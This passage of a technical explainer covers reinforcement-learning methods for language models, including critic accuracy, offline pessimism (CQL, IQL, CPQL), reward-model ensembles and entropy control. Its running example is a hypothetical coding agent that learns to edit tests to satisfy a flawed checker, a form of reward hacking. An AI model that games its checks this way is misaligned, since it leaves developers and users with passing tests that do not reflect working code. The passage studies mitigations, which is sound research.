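| Game sometimes repeats the previous action at random | Little change |
| Passive agent draws on a longer history of data | Declines more slowly, but still falls well behind |
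| Passive agent trains more on the same data | Does worse |
| Passive network learns to copy the active network's outputs | Gap shrinks greatly, and closes in some games |

The last result makes sense because a DQN outputs a value for every action, so copying its outputs also provides targets for actions the active agent didn't take. The first two rows are the most relevant to sharpened policies. As a policy becomes more deterministic, its data become less useful for training another agent's critic, and the forked experiment shows that training on them may even harm a copy of the same agent.

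### Why new data usually correct the error

When an agent collects its own data, an overestimate tends to correct itself. The agent tries the overrated action, gets less reward than the critic predicted, and lowers the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that such errors can even help by encouraging exploration. An agent trained on fixed data can't try the action, so it gets no such correction. Ostrovski and colleagues studied a passive agent that learned from another agent's data and performed worse than that agent. They found that replacing 10% to 20% of the data with the passive agent's own experience substantially reduced the gap, and an even mix eliminated it.

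Fresh data corrects the critic's overestimates but not its underestimates. If the critic values a test edit at 0.95, a greedy coding agent will edit tests, earn zero under the corrected rewards and soon stop. If the critic values asking the user at 0.3, the agent won't ask, and nothing in its new data will show that the true value is 0.9. Underestimates last until the agent explores for some other reason. Fresh data also can't correct a mistaken reward, such as the original checker's 1 for a test edit.

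### Language-model critics score situations, not tokens

PPO's critic estimates V, not Q. At each token, it gives a one-step difference:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

PPO computes the sampled token's advantage as δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} and so on, where λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later differences count. For language models, developers often set γ and λ to 1 and give a reward R only at the end. The sum then simplifies to

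A_t = R − V(s_t)

The policy wrote the text s_{t+1} itself, so the calculation involves no maximum and no untaken next token, and it avoids maximisation bias. But unsampled tokens get no advantage either, and their probabilities change only as a side effect of training on sampled tokens. GRPO, which has no critic, gives every token in a response the same advantage and also leaves unsampled tokens without a score.

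A PPO critic could score an untaken token indirectly. Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so the token's value is V of the longer text. A developer could add a candidate token and run the critic again, but the critic would then be evaluating text that the policy may never have written. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested critics on a related task, ranking alternative next steps in mathematical solutions, and found that they barely beat random guessing.

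### How accurate these critics are

Researchers check critics against the success rate of many continuations sampled from the same text.

In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested value estimates on about 5,000 unfinished solutions to 1,000 mathematics problems. They trained a PPO critic on responses from a fixed 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On new problems, the critic's average error was 0.161, hardly better than the 0.164 from GRPO's baseline, which uses the group's average reward as the estimate at every point. The reference values came from only 20 continuations each, so even a perfect critic could have had an error of up to about 0.09, but that noise affected both methods.

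Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found that the true value often jumps within a response while the critic's prediction stays almost flat. They attribute this partly to the training target. Every position in a response has the same target, the final reward R. If v_t is the prediction at position t and v̄ is the average prediction over the T positions, the loss splits into two parts:

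(1/T) Σ (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (v_t − v̄)²

The second part penalises any variation within the response. With unlimited data and a flexible enough critic, the loss would still be lowest when the critic predicted each text's true value, because better predictions across different responses would outweigh the penalty. But a critic usually sees a particular text only once, and neighbouring positions produce very similar updates. Li and colleagues reduced the problem by training the critic on only three well-separated positions per response. Its squared error, measured relative to each response's average, fell by 36% at 30% of the way through responses, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%.

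With λ = 1, the difference between two neighbouring tokens' advantages is exactly the change in the critic's prediction, so the direction of that change determines which token gets more credit. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether PPO critics get the direction right. At five checkpoints in the training of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, they divided each response at nine places and sampled 128 continuations from each. The critic's prediction moved in the right direction 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, compared with about 50% for guessing. In one solution, the false claim that "the only solution is x=0" lowered the chance of success by 0.992, but the critic predicted a rise of 0.036.

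Their improved critic uses an identity that follows from Bayes' rule. If success is a yes-or-no outcome, adding token a changes the log-odds of success by

ln [P(a | success) / P(a | failure)]

Here P(a | success) is how often the policy writes a at this point in responses that go on to succeed. For the coding agent's question, with success measured by the user's outcome, the probability is about 0.0128 given success and 0.0033 given failure. Their ratio of 3.8 raises the chance of success from 0.70 to 0.90. The question's rarity cancels out of the ratio but leaves few examples for estimating it, since a thousand runs would contain about nine questions followed by success and one followed by failure.

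TPPO's critic predicts the change in value at each token and adds up the changes. With the policy fixed, it predicted the direction of the change correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic trained with the same loss. Although this is close to chance, training with TPPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 37.5% to 45.9%. The critic's estimates of the overall level of value may have helped more than its predictions of local changes. At the last four checkpoints, the sign of TPPO's advantages matched a Monte Carlo reference 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the sign of standard PPO's did.

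These inaccuracies do less harm than they would in Q-learning. With λ = 1, an error in V(s_t) makes the updates noisier without changing their average direction, at least before clipping, because V(s_t) doesn't depend on which token the policy sampled next. With a smaller λ, the critic's errors also bias the updates.

All three studies tested critics on text that the policy had sampled, where critics should be most accurate. The results give little reason to trust a critic's score for a token that the policy never samples.

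### Giving every token a value

Sampling continuations can replace the critic. VinePPO returns to intermediate points in a response, samples several continuations from each and uses their average reward as V(s). The estimate is unbiased with any number of continuations, but noisy with only a few. A developer can use the same technique to value a token the policy would not choose, by forcing that token and letting the policy continue. However, the technique takes a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues' accuracy test needed 1,152 continuations per response to value just nine points.

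A random policy can be much faster to run than a trained one. *ProAct* (2026) trains language models to play games such as 2048. A 4-billion-parameter model takes three to six seconds to choose one move, while a program that moves at random can finish more than 1,000 games in under three seconds. *ProAct* therefore estimates a position's value by averaging the random program's results. The estimate has little noise, but it measures the value for a random player, not for the model.

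He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, show that the values of a random player can sometimes be enough to find the best action. They evaluate a policy that gives all |A| available actions equal probability, so the backup uses an average instead of a maximum:

Q(s,a) = r + (1/|A|) Σ_a′ Q(s′,a′)

A random policy gives every action some probability, and estimating its values doesn't involve taking a maximum over actions, which would tend to select overestimates. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, Q(s,a) is the chance of success after taking action a in state s and then choosing at random.

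He et al. prove that always taking the action with the highest Q is optimal under three conditions: each action has only one possible result, different actions never lead to the same situation, and the final reward is all or nothing. Under these conditions, an action's Q is positive exactly when at least one continuation succeeds. If success is possible, the action with the highest Q must therefore have a positive value, so success remains possible after taking it. Since this holds at every step, always choosing that action leads to a correct answer.

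Writing a mathematical solution meets these conditions because adding a token always has the same result, but asking a user a question doesn't because the reply is uncertain. Suppose the coding agent can use the reply in ten ways, one of which succeeds 90% of the time while the other nine always fail. The random policy chooses among them with equal probability, so asking is worth only 0.09. If a repair succeeds 70% of the time whatever the agent does afterwards, the method chooses the repair, although an agent that used replies well would succeed more often by asking. He et al. acknowledge that their conditions may not hold with tool calls or intermediate feedback.

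Exact random-policy values are also useless for long texts. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10^511 different responses of 100 tokens. Even if 10^200 of them were correct, choosing tokens at random would succeed about once in 10^311 attempts. No feasible amount of sampling could estimate such values, and a softmax over them would be almost uniform.

The practical algorithm, ROVER, therefore departs a long way from the theorem. It samples responses from the current model instead of a random one, and defines a token's value by how much training has changed its log-probability:

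Q(s,v) = ρ [ln π(v|s) − ln π_old(v|s)]

Here π_old is the model that generated the batch, and ρ is a temperature, normally 1. For each sampled token, the target is the response's reward minus the group average, plus the average of Q over the whole vocabulary at the next position.

At the first update on each batch, π and π_old are identical, so every Q is zero and the update points in the same direction as an ordinary policy-gradient step that uses the reward minus the group average. Once the model has changed, the average of Q over the vocabulary also affects the update. In the earlier three-token example, rewarding the first token moved the probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.74, 0.18 and 0.07. The average of Q at that position would be −0.19, which lowers the target for the token before it. Rare tokens count as much as common ones in this average, so the method discourages updates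 that make many alternatives less likely.

This seems to work well in mathematics. With Qwen3-8B-Base, ROVER averaged 48.4% on six mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark, compared with 41.1% for the best of four other methods. The lead was smaller with the 4-billion-parameter version, 36.5% to 35.3%. When He and colleagues removed the vocabulary average, entropy collapsed and the chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts fell sharply. They tested models of up to 8 billion parameters and trained them only on mathematical tasks.

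ROVER's gains don't show that its values for unsampled tokens are accurate. Its training loss covers only sampled tokens. Training on those tokens also shifts the probabilities of all the others, which determines their values. If the coding agent never asked a question during training, ROVER's value for asking would reflect what the agent had learned from repairs and test edits, with no information about how users would respond.

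## Scoring unfamiliar actions conservatively

When a critic is trained on fixed data, no new data corrects the score of an action it has overrated. One remedy is pessimism, which means lowering an action's score when the data contain little about it. If the action is bad, the lower score does no harm and can keep the policy from choosing it. If the action is good, the policy may pass it over, but the loss is only the difference in value between that action and whatever the policy does instead.

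When an agent can gather new data, designers often give uncertain actions a bonus instead of a penalty, so that the agent tries them. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) point out in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* that their penalty is this bonus with its sign flipped.

### What pessimism guarantees

Take a single decision. Let r̂(a) be an action's average logged reward and q(a) its true mean reward. Let U(a) be an error margin wide enough that, with high probability, r̂(a) is within U(a) of q(a) for every action at once. The pessimistic rule picks the action â with the highest r̂ − U. If a* is the best action, then

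q(â) ≥ r̂(â) − U(â) ≥ r̂(a*) − U(a*) ≥ q(a*) − 2U(a*)

The first and last steps use the error margins, and the middle step holds because â had the highest lower bound. The loss is therefore at most 2U(a*), which depends only on how well the data cover the best action. For a rule that picks the action with the highest average, the same argument gives a bound of U(a*) + U(â), and â may be an action with a single, lucky trial in the data.

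Suppose the coding agent's logs contain corrected rewards and the averages equal the true values. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of about 1.55/√n for an action with n logs, if all three margins are to hold together with 95% probability.

| Logs | Questions among them | Lower bound for repairing | Lower bound for asking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 | Repair |
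| 10,000 | 100 | 0.68 | 0.75 | Ask |

The choice changes at about 4,800 logs, which contain about 48 questions. This kind of pessimism can therefore find a rare good action if the logs contain enough examples of it.

Jin and colleagues extend the argument to decisions with many steps. They trace part of a learned policy's loss to what they call spurious correlation: like the maximum in Q-learning, the policy tends to pick actions whose estimates are too high by chance. If no estimate is too high, this part can't increase the loss. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) writes what remains as

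loss ≤ 2 Σ_t γ^t E[U(s_t, a_t)]

where the expectation is over the situations and actions that the best policy would encounter. For a class of problems with linear structure, Jin and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) measures coverage by C*, the largest ratio of how often the best policy takes an action in a situation to how often the logs show it. For a single decision, the pessimistic rule's loss is of order √(C*/N), where N is the number of logs. If the best policy always asks and the logging policy asks with probability 0.01, C* is 100, and 10,000 logs give a loss of about √(100/10,000) = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the logs never show the best action, C* is infinite and the result guarantees nothing.

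Conservative scoring isn't always the best rule. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that when the logging policy takes the best action more than half the time, copying the most common action does better, with an error that shrinks exponentially in N. Copying therefore suits a sharpened policy that has settled on the right action. But the coding agent has settled on repairing, so copying it would keep the mistake. You can't tell which case applies from the action frequencies alone.

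### Conservative Q-learning

Error margins are hard to compute for a neural network. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid them by changing the critic's loss. With μ as the logging policy and π as the policy under evaluation, conservative Q-learning (CQL) minimises

α (E_π[Q(s,a)] − E_μ[Q(s,a)]) + ½ E_μ[(Q(s,a) − target)²]

averaged over logged situations. The last term is the usual Bellman loss. The term with α pushes down the values of actions that π favours and pushes up the values of logged actions.

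If the critic is a table, setting the derivative for each action to zero gives α(π − μ) + μ(Q − target) = 0, so

Q(s,a) = target − α (π(a|s)/μ(a|s) − 1)

The penalty is α times the importance weight minus one. An action that π takes more often than the logging policy loses value, and one that π takes less often gains a little, so individual values can still be too high. Averaged over π's own actions, however, the penalty is

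α Σ (π(a|s) − μ(a|s))²/μ(a|s)

which is never negative. This sum is the chi-squared divergence that also appeared in the penalties against reward hacking. The policy's estimated value is therefore a lower bound on its true value, and over many steps the penalties add up. With finite data, α must also be large enough to outweigh the sampling error.

A policy that always asks has an importance weight of 1/0.01 = 100. With α = 0.01, its penalty is 0.01 × 99 = 0.99, which lowers the value of asking from 0.9 to about −0.09. A policy that always repairs loses only 0.0001 from its value of 0.70, so it scores far higher even though asking is the better action. Always asking would score higher only if α were below about 0.002.

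The result is less extreme if CQL can choose a mixture of actions. Kumar and colleagues prove that maximising the conservative value amounts to maximising estimated reward minus the penalty. Under the best compromise between the two, the coding agent asks about 11% of the time, up from 1%. This raises the true value from 0.701 to 0.722, only about a tenth of the available improvement.

The penalty also doesn't depend on the number of logs. With a million logs, the company would know the value of asking almost exactly, yet a fixed α of 0.01 would still subtract 0.99. Kumar and colleagues note that the lower bound requires a smaller α as the data grow, but the company would have to make that change.

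In the experiments on simulated robots, conservatism mattered most when the data came from a mixture of good and bad policies. The expert data are closer to what a sharpened policy would produce. On Hopper, the one-legged robot from the previous section, an ordinary actor-critic method trained on expert data scored 0.7 on a scale where 100 is expert level. CQL's conservatism prevented this collapse, but its score of 109.9 was barely higher than the 109.0 achieved by simply copying the logged actions.

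### Never asking about unseen actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, needs no penalty on unseen actions because it never evaluates them during training. It fits V(s) to the Q values of logged actions with an asymmetric squared loss:

|κ − 1[u < 0]| u², where u = Q(s,a) − V(s)

With κ = 0.5, V is the ordinary average. As κ approaches 1, the loss penalizes underestimates much more than overestimates, and V approaches the highest value among logged actions. IQL then uses r + γV(s′) as the target for Q. Because V depends only on the situation, IQL doesn't treat a lucky outcome after one action as evidence of a good choice.

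The method still discounts rare actions, though less visibly. With the coding agent's logging probabilities and corrected values, V is 0.701 at κ = 0.5, only 0.716 at κ = 0.9, 0.80 at κ = 0.99 and 0.88 at κ = 0.999. In a noisy data set, a κ high enough for V to reflect an action taken once in a hundred times would also make V reflect errors that are equally rare.

To get a policy from these values, IQL copies logged actions with weights of exp(b(Q − V)), where b sets how strongly it favours good actions. The new policy is as likely to ask as to repair only when e^(0.2b) = 98.9, or b ≈ 23. At b = 10, it asks about 7% of the time. If the logs contain no questions, IQL has no examples of asking to copy at any value of b.

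The third common approach, policy constraints, keeps the learned policy close to the logging policy, for example with a KL penalty, so that the critic rarely has to score unfamiliar actions. Kumar and colleagues object that most such methods must first estimate the logging policy, which is difficult when the data come from several sources. This is less of a problem for a language model trained on its own output, because the model's own probabilities are available. The usual KL penalty in language-model training is a constraint of this kind, and it does not correct the scores themselves.

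### Recent variants

Newer methods mostly try to be less pessimistic. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep CQL's penalty but change the target. CQL uses one logged step and then the critic's prediction for an action chosen by π. Their method, CPQL, follows the logged run for several steps and blends the two sources of information:

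target_t = r_t + γ [(1 − λ) Q(s_{t+1}, π) + λ target_{t+1}]

The values then converge to those of a mixture that follows the logging policy with probability λ and π otherwise. The logging policy's part is estimated from real data, so a smaller α is enough.

The next table shows their average scores on D4RL, a standard collection of logs from simulated robots. A score of 0 is random play and 100 is expert level. Kim and Oh reran some of the older methods and took other scores from earlier papers.

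| Data | Copying logged actions | CQL | IQL | CPQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, random logs (3 sets) | 2.4 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 30.5 |
| Locomotion, expert logs (3 sets) | 102.1 | 100.4 | 104.8 | 108.0 |
| All locomotion (15 sets) | 49.6 | 67.3 | 68.9 | 83.5 |
| Maze navigation (6 sets) | 20.0 | 50.6 | 63.0 | 66.3 |
| Hand manipulation (8 sets) | 11.7 | 11.7 | 14.8 | 20.8 |

CPQL scores highest in every row, although another recent method reached 79.6 on all locomotion. CPQL was also much less sensitive to α than CQL in the reported tests. But the differences nearly disappear on expert logs, where the data contain few alternatives to learn from. The mixture also has a drawback when the logging policy is near-deterministic, because with λ = 0.5 it would still repair at least 49% of the time, however good asking was.

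Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Quantile Q-Learning* that learning only from logged actions is too conservative, so they also let the critic evaluate some of the learned policy's own actions. They fit V to a quantile of the Q values, using roughly the 63rd percentile for logged actions and the 43rd for actions the policy proposes. An unfamiliar action can then influence the estimate, but it needs a higher Q value to do so than a logged action would.

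### Ensembles of reward models

With reward models, the usual way to measure uncertainty is to train several on the same comparisons, with different random starts or different resamples of the labels. A pessimistic score is then either the lowest of their scores or the mean minus some multiple of their spread. These can be the same thing. Zhang and colleagues, who studied pessimistic critics, score an action with two critics as

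(Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − β |Q₁ − Q₂|/2

At β = 1, the value they use throughout, this equals the smaller of Q₁ and Q₂.

An ensemble detects only errors on which its members differ. Suppose three reward models all overrate test edits by 0.5, and each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their lowest score will be too high by about 0.42 on average. With a hundred such models, it would still be too high by about 0.25, because taking the minimum lowers the score only through the independent errors.

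Ensemble members can share an error for several reasons. If the people who labelled the comparisons liked confident answers regardless of accuracy, every resample of their labels has the same bias. If no labelled pair contains a question to the user, no resample contains one either. Each member's score for asking a question then depends on its starting weights, and members built on the same pretrained model start with the same representations. They may therefore give similar scores to a response that none of them was trained to score. If members start with different random weights, their scores may differ, but the size of the difference depends on the initialisation and not the number of labels.

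Experiments give limited support to ensembles. Kumar and colleagues found that the minimum over an ensemble of critics still tended to overestimate values. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) included a reward ensemble as a baseline for training a language model, and the ensemble improved true reward only slightly over the starting policy.

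A developer could instead train a single reward model to be pessimistic by borrowing CQL's idea and adding a term α(E_π[r] − E_data[r]) to the Bradley–Terry loss. This term lowers the scores of responses that the current policy writes more often than they appear in the labelled data. If a kind of response has no labels at all, nothing else in the loss counteracts the term, so the score would keep falling until some other limit stopped it. This would make both test edits and questions unattractive to the policy.

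### Optimising for the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues apply pessimism to the reward function as a whole. They start from Laidlaw and colleagues' correlated proxies. Many possible true rewards have the same correlation r with a given proxy, and Liu and colleagues train the policy to do well under the worst of them.

This worst case has a closed form. In standardised units, every candidate reward is r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times something uncorrelated with the proxy. The worst candidate assigns low reward to exactly those changes in behaviour that the proxy doesn't account for. With G̃ and G again as the policy's standardised gains in proxy and true reward,

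G ≥ r G̃ − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − G̃²)

and the method maximises the right-hand side. Compared with the earlier chi-squared penalty, it subtracts G̃² from the divergence, and it penalises more heavily relative to the proxy gain when r is small. At r = 0.4, the ratio of penalty to proxy gain is 2.5 times as large.

Subtracting G̃² from χ² makes almost no difference for rare actions. If the coding agent switched entirely to test edits, χ² would be 999 and χ² − G̃² would be 998.6. The bound on G would be about −6 standard deviations, so the method would reject the change. If the agent switched to always asking, the bound would be about −3.5, although the real gain is +0.4.

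Liu and colleagues trained policies in the same five settings as Laidlaw and colleagues. Their method had the best worst-case reward and stayed competitive on true reward. The first result is unsurprising, since the method optimises the quantity they used to measure worst-case reward. It is more useful that they also chose r by worst-case reward, because this let them set the strength of the penalty without the true reward.

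Experiments by Liu and colleagues also show how hard it is to recognise rare behaviour. A separate network estimates how much more often the new policy reaches each situation and action than the reference policy does. In the original implementation of the chi-squared method, this network had too little training, and the new policy still visited situations that the reference never did. Training the network longer reduced such visits. The network detected none in the pandemic and insulin environments, but Liu and colleagues suggest that it may have missed rare events. The worst possible reward has no lower limit in situations the reference never reaches, so they left runs with such visits out of the worst-case scores and reported their frequency separately.

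Considering every correlated reward can also make a policy too cautious. Liu and colleagues therefore tried a version that limits the rewards to weighted sums of known features, such as speed and commuting time. It did best when the features were the right ones, but did worse when the evaluation used features missing from training.

### Does conservative training make later hacking worse?

Developers often train a model on fixed data first and then continue with fresh samples. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that being conservative in the first stage makes the second more vulnerable, although it might be expected to protect it.

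They trained Qwen3-14B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to labelled comparisons without a separate reward model. A parameter β controls how strongly DPO holds the policy to its starting point. They then trained each resulting model on school-level mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the proxy reward and the share of correct answers as the true measure. They measured damage as the area where the proxy exceeds accuracy, each taken relative to its starting value.

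| β | Hacking area | Spread among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

With only three settings, the areas would come out in this order one time in six even if β had no effect, so the reported p-value below 0.05 can't be right. The power law that Sahoo and colleagues fit has three free parameters, so it passes through all three points by construction, as they acknowledge.

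The proposed mechanism doesn't fit the data either. A larger β is supposed to lower entropy, leaving the policy with a narrow range of responses that the reward models score inaccurately. But all three models had an entropy of about 0.81 to 0.82 before the second stage, too small a difference to explain a nearly fivefold increase in hacking. The most conservative model's responses were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data, not further away.

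In theory, the opposite should happen. The ideal DPO policy is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β), so a larger β weakens the effect of the reward. The paper's derivation concludes that entropy rises with β, or at least doesn't fall, but the proposition it is meant to prove states the reverse. The derivation also omits a term for the reference policy's probabilities, so even the corrected proposition holds in general only if the reference is uniform.

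The measurements raise further doubts. In the run with the smallest β, the gap fell to about −3 million. The formula divides accuracy by its starting value, so a starting accuracy of zero in the measured batch would produce numbers of that size. In every run the gap was negative most of the time, so accuracy was usually ahead of the proxy on this scale, but the area counts only the positive stretches. The KL penalty in the second stage also grew with β, so the runs differed in more than their offline training.

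The study therefore doesn't establish that conservative offline training causes reward hacking. It also tested a constraint on the policy rather than pessimistic scores, and its second stage used the ensemble's mean without subtracting its spread. There is better evidence for the weaker claim that excessive pessimism can carry over into the next stage and hurt performance. When Kim and Oh continued training CQL agents with fresh data, a larger α led to a steeper initial drop in performance.

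### The cost of caution

Pessimistic scoring can't distinguish a bad action from an untested one. If the logs contain neither questions nor test edits, every method here that penalises unfamiliarity lowers the scores of both. This is worthwhile when most unfamiliar actions are bad, or when a single mistake is very harmful. For example, a hospital choosing doses from old records would accept missing some good treatments to avoid a dangerous one.

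For the coding agent, however, the pessimistic rule selects repairing when there are 1,000 logs, which loses 0.2 in value on every task compared with asking. A few dozen more questions in the logs would have reversed the choice. If the company then deploys a policy that always repairs, new logs won't correct the mistake, because the policy never asks. The number of questions stays at ten, so the error margin for asking never shrinks.

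## Keeping alternatives in the data

A pessimistic coding agent never asks an eleventh question, so the company never learns that asking is better. The company can avoid this by training the agent to keep asking occasionally. Several methods stop a policy from abandoning its alternatives. Most are designed to help the policy find better solutions, but they also change how much an evaluator can learn about the alternatives.

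### Rewarding the policy for staying uncertain

The oldest method adds an entropy bonus of strength λ to the training objective. For a single decision, the policy then maximises

Σ π(a) r(a) + λ H(π)

and the best policy is a softmax of the rewards:

π(a) ∝ exp(r(a)/λ)

The starting probabilities don't appear in this formula, whereas under a KL penalty an action that started out rare stays at a disadvantage. The table shows the best policy for the coding agent, first with corrected rewards (0.7 for repairing, 0.9 for asking and 0 for editing a test) and then with the flawed checker's rewards (0.7, 0 and 1, in the same order).

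| λ | Corrected: repair | Corrected: ask | Corrected: edit test | Checker: repair | Checker: ask | Checker: edit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.8% | 98.2% | almost 0 | 0.2% | almost 0 | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 11.9% | 88.1% | 0.01% | 4.7% | 0.004% | 95.3% |
| 0.3 | 32.8% | 64.0% | 3.2% | 26.2% | 2.5% | 71.2% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 44.9% | 18.3% | 35.1% | 17.4% | 47.4% |

The bonus keeps the agent trying every option some of the time, but it doesn't correct the scores. With the flawed checker and a bonus strength of 0.3, the agent still asks some questions but edits tests 71% of the time.

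During training, the bonus works like an extra advantage of λ(−ln π(a) − H). At the agent's current probabilities, that is 4.5λ for asking and 6.8λ for editing the test, which is rarer. Asking has an advantage of −0.693 under the flawed checker, so λ must exceed about 0.15 before the agent starts to ask more often.

### Why the bonus works poorly on language models

Entropy bonuses are standard in robotics and games, where there are few actions to choose from. Suppose one token earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and the entropy bonus has weight λ = 0.1. With three tokens, the best policy chooses the rewarded token 99.99% of the time. With a vocabulary of 128,000, it does so only 15% of the time, because each of the other tokens keeps a small probability and these add up to 85%.

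The problem grows with response length. If only one response of 100 tokens is correct, any λ above about 0.00085 makes the ideal policy wrong more often than right. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proves a performance bound in which the loss from the bonus is λ times the logarithm of the number of possible responses divided by the number of optimal ones. In a simulated task with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when five or fewer were. Real training stops long before it reaches the ideal policy, so a small bonus may do less harm than this.

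Shen computes entropy only over the more likely tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one, so the entropy bonus doesn't reward the policy for spreading probability over the rest of the vocabulary.

A constant λ can also stop working partway through training. In one of Shen's runs, entropy was stable at first but fluctuated sharply after step 200, while performance levelled off. Shen therefore raises λ when entropy falls below a chosen range and lowers it when entropy rises above that range. Jin and colleagues similarly kept entropy near its starting level by increasing the strength of their bonus by a fixed amount at each step when entropy was below that level and decreasing it by the same amount at each step when entropy was above it.

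### Clipping holds back rare tokens

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that PPO's clipping restrains rare tokens far more than common ones. With the usual cap of 20%, one batch can raise a successful token's probability from 0.01 to at most 0.012. The same cap would let a token at 0.9 rise to 1.08, but probabilities can't exceed 1, so the cap never restrains it. In *DAPO*'s runs, the tokens that hit the cap had an average probability below 0.2.

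*DAPO* raises the upper limit to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%. The rare token can now rise from 0.01 to 0.0128 in one batch. Because these increases compound, reaching 0.5 takes at least 16 batches, compared with at least 22 at the old limit. When the developers added their changes one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the raised limit increased the AIME 2024 score from 36 to 38. The largest gain, from 42 to 50, came from replacing prompts on which every response succeeded or every response failed.

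Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the effect of each limit. In a language model, one token usually has most of the probability. Its probability can't grow by 20% and rarely shrinks by 20% in one batch, so clipping mostly affects rare tokens. The upper limit lowers entropy by cutting off rewards that would make rare tokens more common. The lower limit raises entropy by cutting off penalties that would make them rarer.

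The proof covers a softmax policy in which one token is dominant enough at each point. Experiments with random rewards, which contain nothing to learn, separated the effect of clipping from that of learning. Entropy fell in models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. With both clipping limits at 20%, the upper limit had the stronger effect. Entropy did not fall in this way for a near-uniform policy.

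They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on real mathematics rewards, with three runs per setting. The table shows averages over four benchmarks.

| Clipping | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 20% | 38.0% | 53.5% |
| No lower limit | 35.6% | 50.2% |
| No upper limit | 38.2% | 58.5% |

Removing the upper limit helped when the model had many attempts but made almost no difference when it had only one. Jin and colleagues also found that raising the upper limit to 28% prevented entropy collapse, while loosening the lower limit to 28% made the collapse worse.

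Rounding can unintentionally shift these limits. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, found that common training software rounds log-probabilities to a 16-bit format before computing the ratio. They prove that this makes the ratio too large on average. Rewarded tokens then reach the upper limit too early and penalised tokens reach the lower limit too late, both of which reduce entropy. Using full precision for the log-probabilities removes the problem.

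### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

A small fraction of tokens accounts for much of the covariance that lowers entropy, so Cui and colleagues act only on those tokens. For each sampled token y, they compute

(ln π(y) − average ln π) × (A(y) − average A)

Clip-Cov stops a tiny share of the high-scoring tokens from contributing to the update. KL-Cov lets them contribute but adds a KL penalty that discourages large changes to their probabilities.

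Tokens score high if they are likely and rewarded, or unlikely and penalised. If the coding agent's three options made up the whole batch, a question penalised by the flawed checker would score about 3.1, a repair almost 0 and a rewarded test edit −2.1. Clip-Cov would therefore protect some questions from the mistaken penalty, but would not stop the reward for test edits.

verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the verl training software, gives Cui and colleagues' results on seven mathematics benchmarks. The averages below are simple means of those seven scores and differ slightly from the published averages.

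| Method | 7B model: AIME 2024 | 7B model: average | 32B model: AIME 2024 | 32B model: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.2 | 39.1 | 21.8 | 45.2 |
| Raised upper limit | 18.1 | 39.8 | 35.6 | 46.5 |
| Clip-Cov | 22.1 | 41.7 | 32.3 | 50.6 |
| KL-Cov | 22.6 | 41.1 | 36.8 | 51.6 |

On the larger model, raising the upper limit did almost as well as KL-Cov on AIME 2024, but it lowered the score on MATH-500, an easier benchmark, from 84.2 to 77.2. The gains on the 7-billion-parameter model were much smaller for every method.

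### One practitioner's five attempts

In the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes trying most of these methods in turn on a 4-billion-parameter search agent.

In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and learning stalled although nothing crashed. The next two versions used a constant entropy bonus. Entropy still collapsed when the bonus was too small, and the output became incoherent when it was too large. Verma concludes that a global bonus has no stable setting, but that conclusion applies only to constant bonuses, since Jin and colleagues' adjustable bonus held entropy near a target.

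In the fourth version, a raised upper limit delayed the collapse long enough that a short test would have made the problem look solved. The fifth version combined the raised limit with Clip-Cov on 0.02% of tokens. Entropy oscillated, and Verma first recorded an equilibrium at 0.73, then corrected the claim because entropy was drifting towards 0.64 by step 750. Accuracy on one question-answering benchmark rose by 8.4 percentage points between steps 500 and 750 while entropy slowly fell.

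These are single runs of a system that kept changing, so they can't isolate the effect of Clip-Cov. Verma also reports a later run in which Clip-Cov didn't prevent a collapse in response length. The most reusable observation may be a warning sign from another set of failed runs, in which the number of search steps per task became erratic about 15 training steps before the reward fell.

### Protecting a short list of candidates

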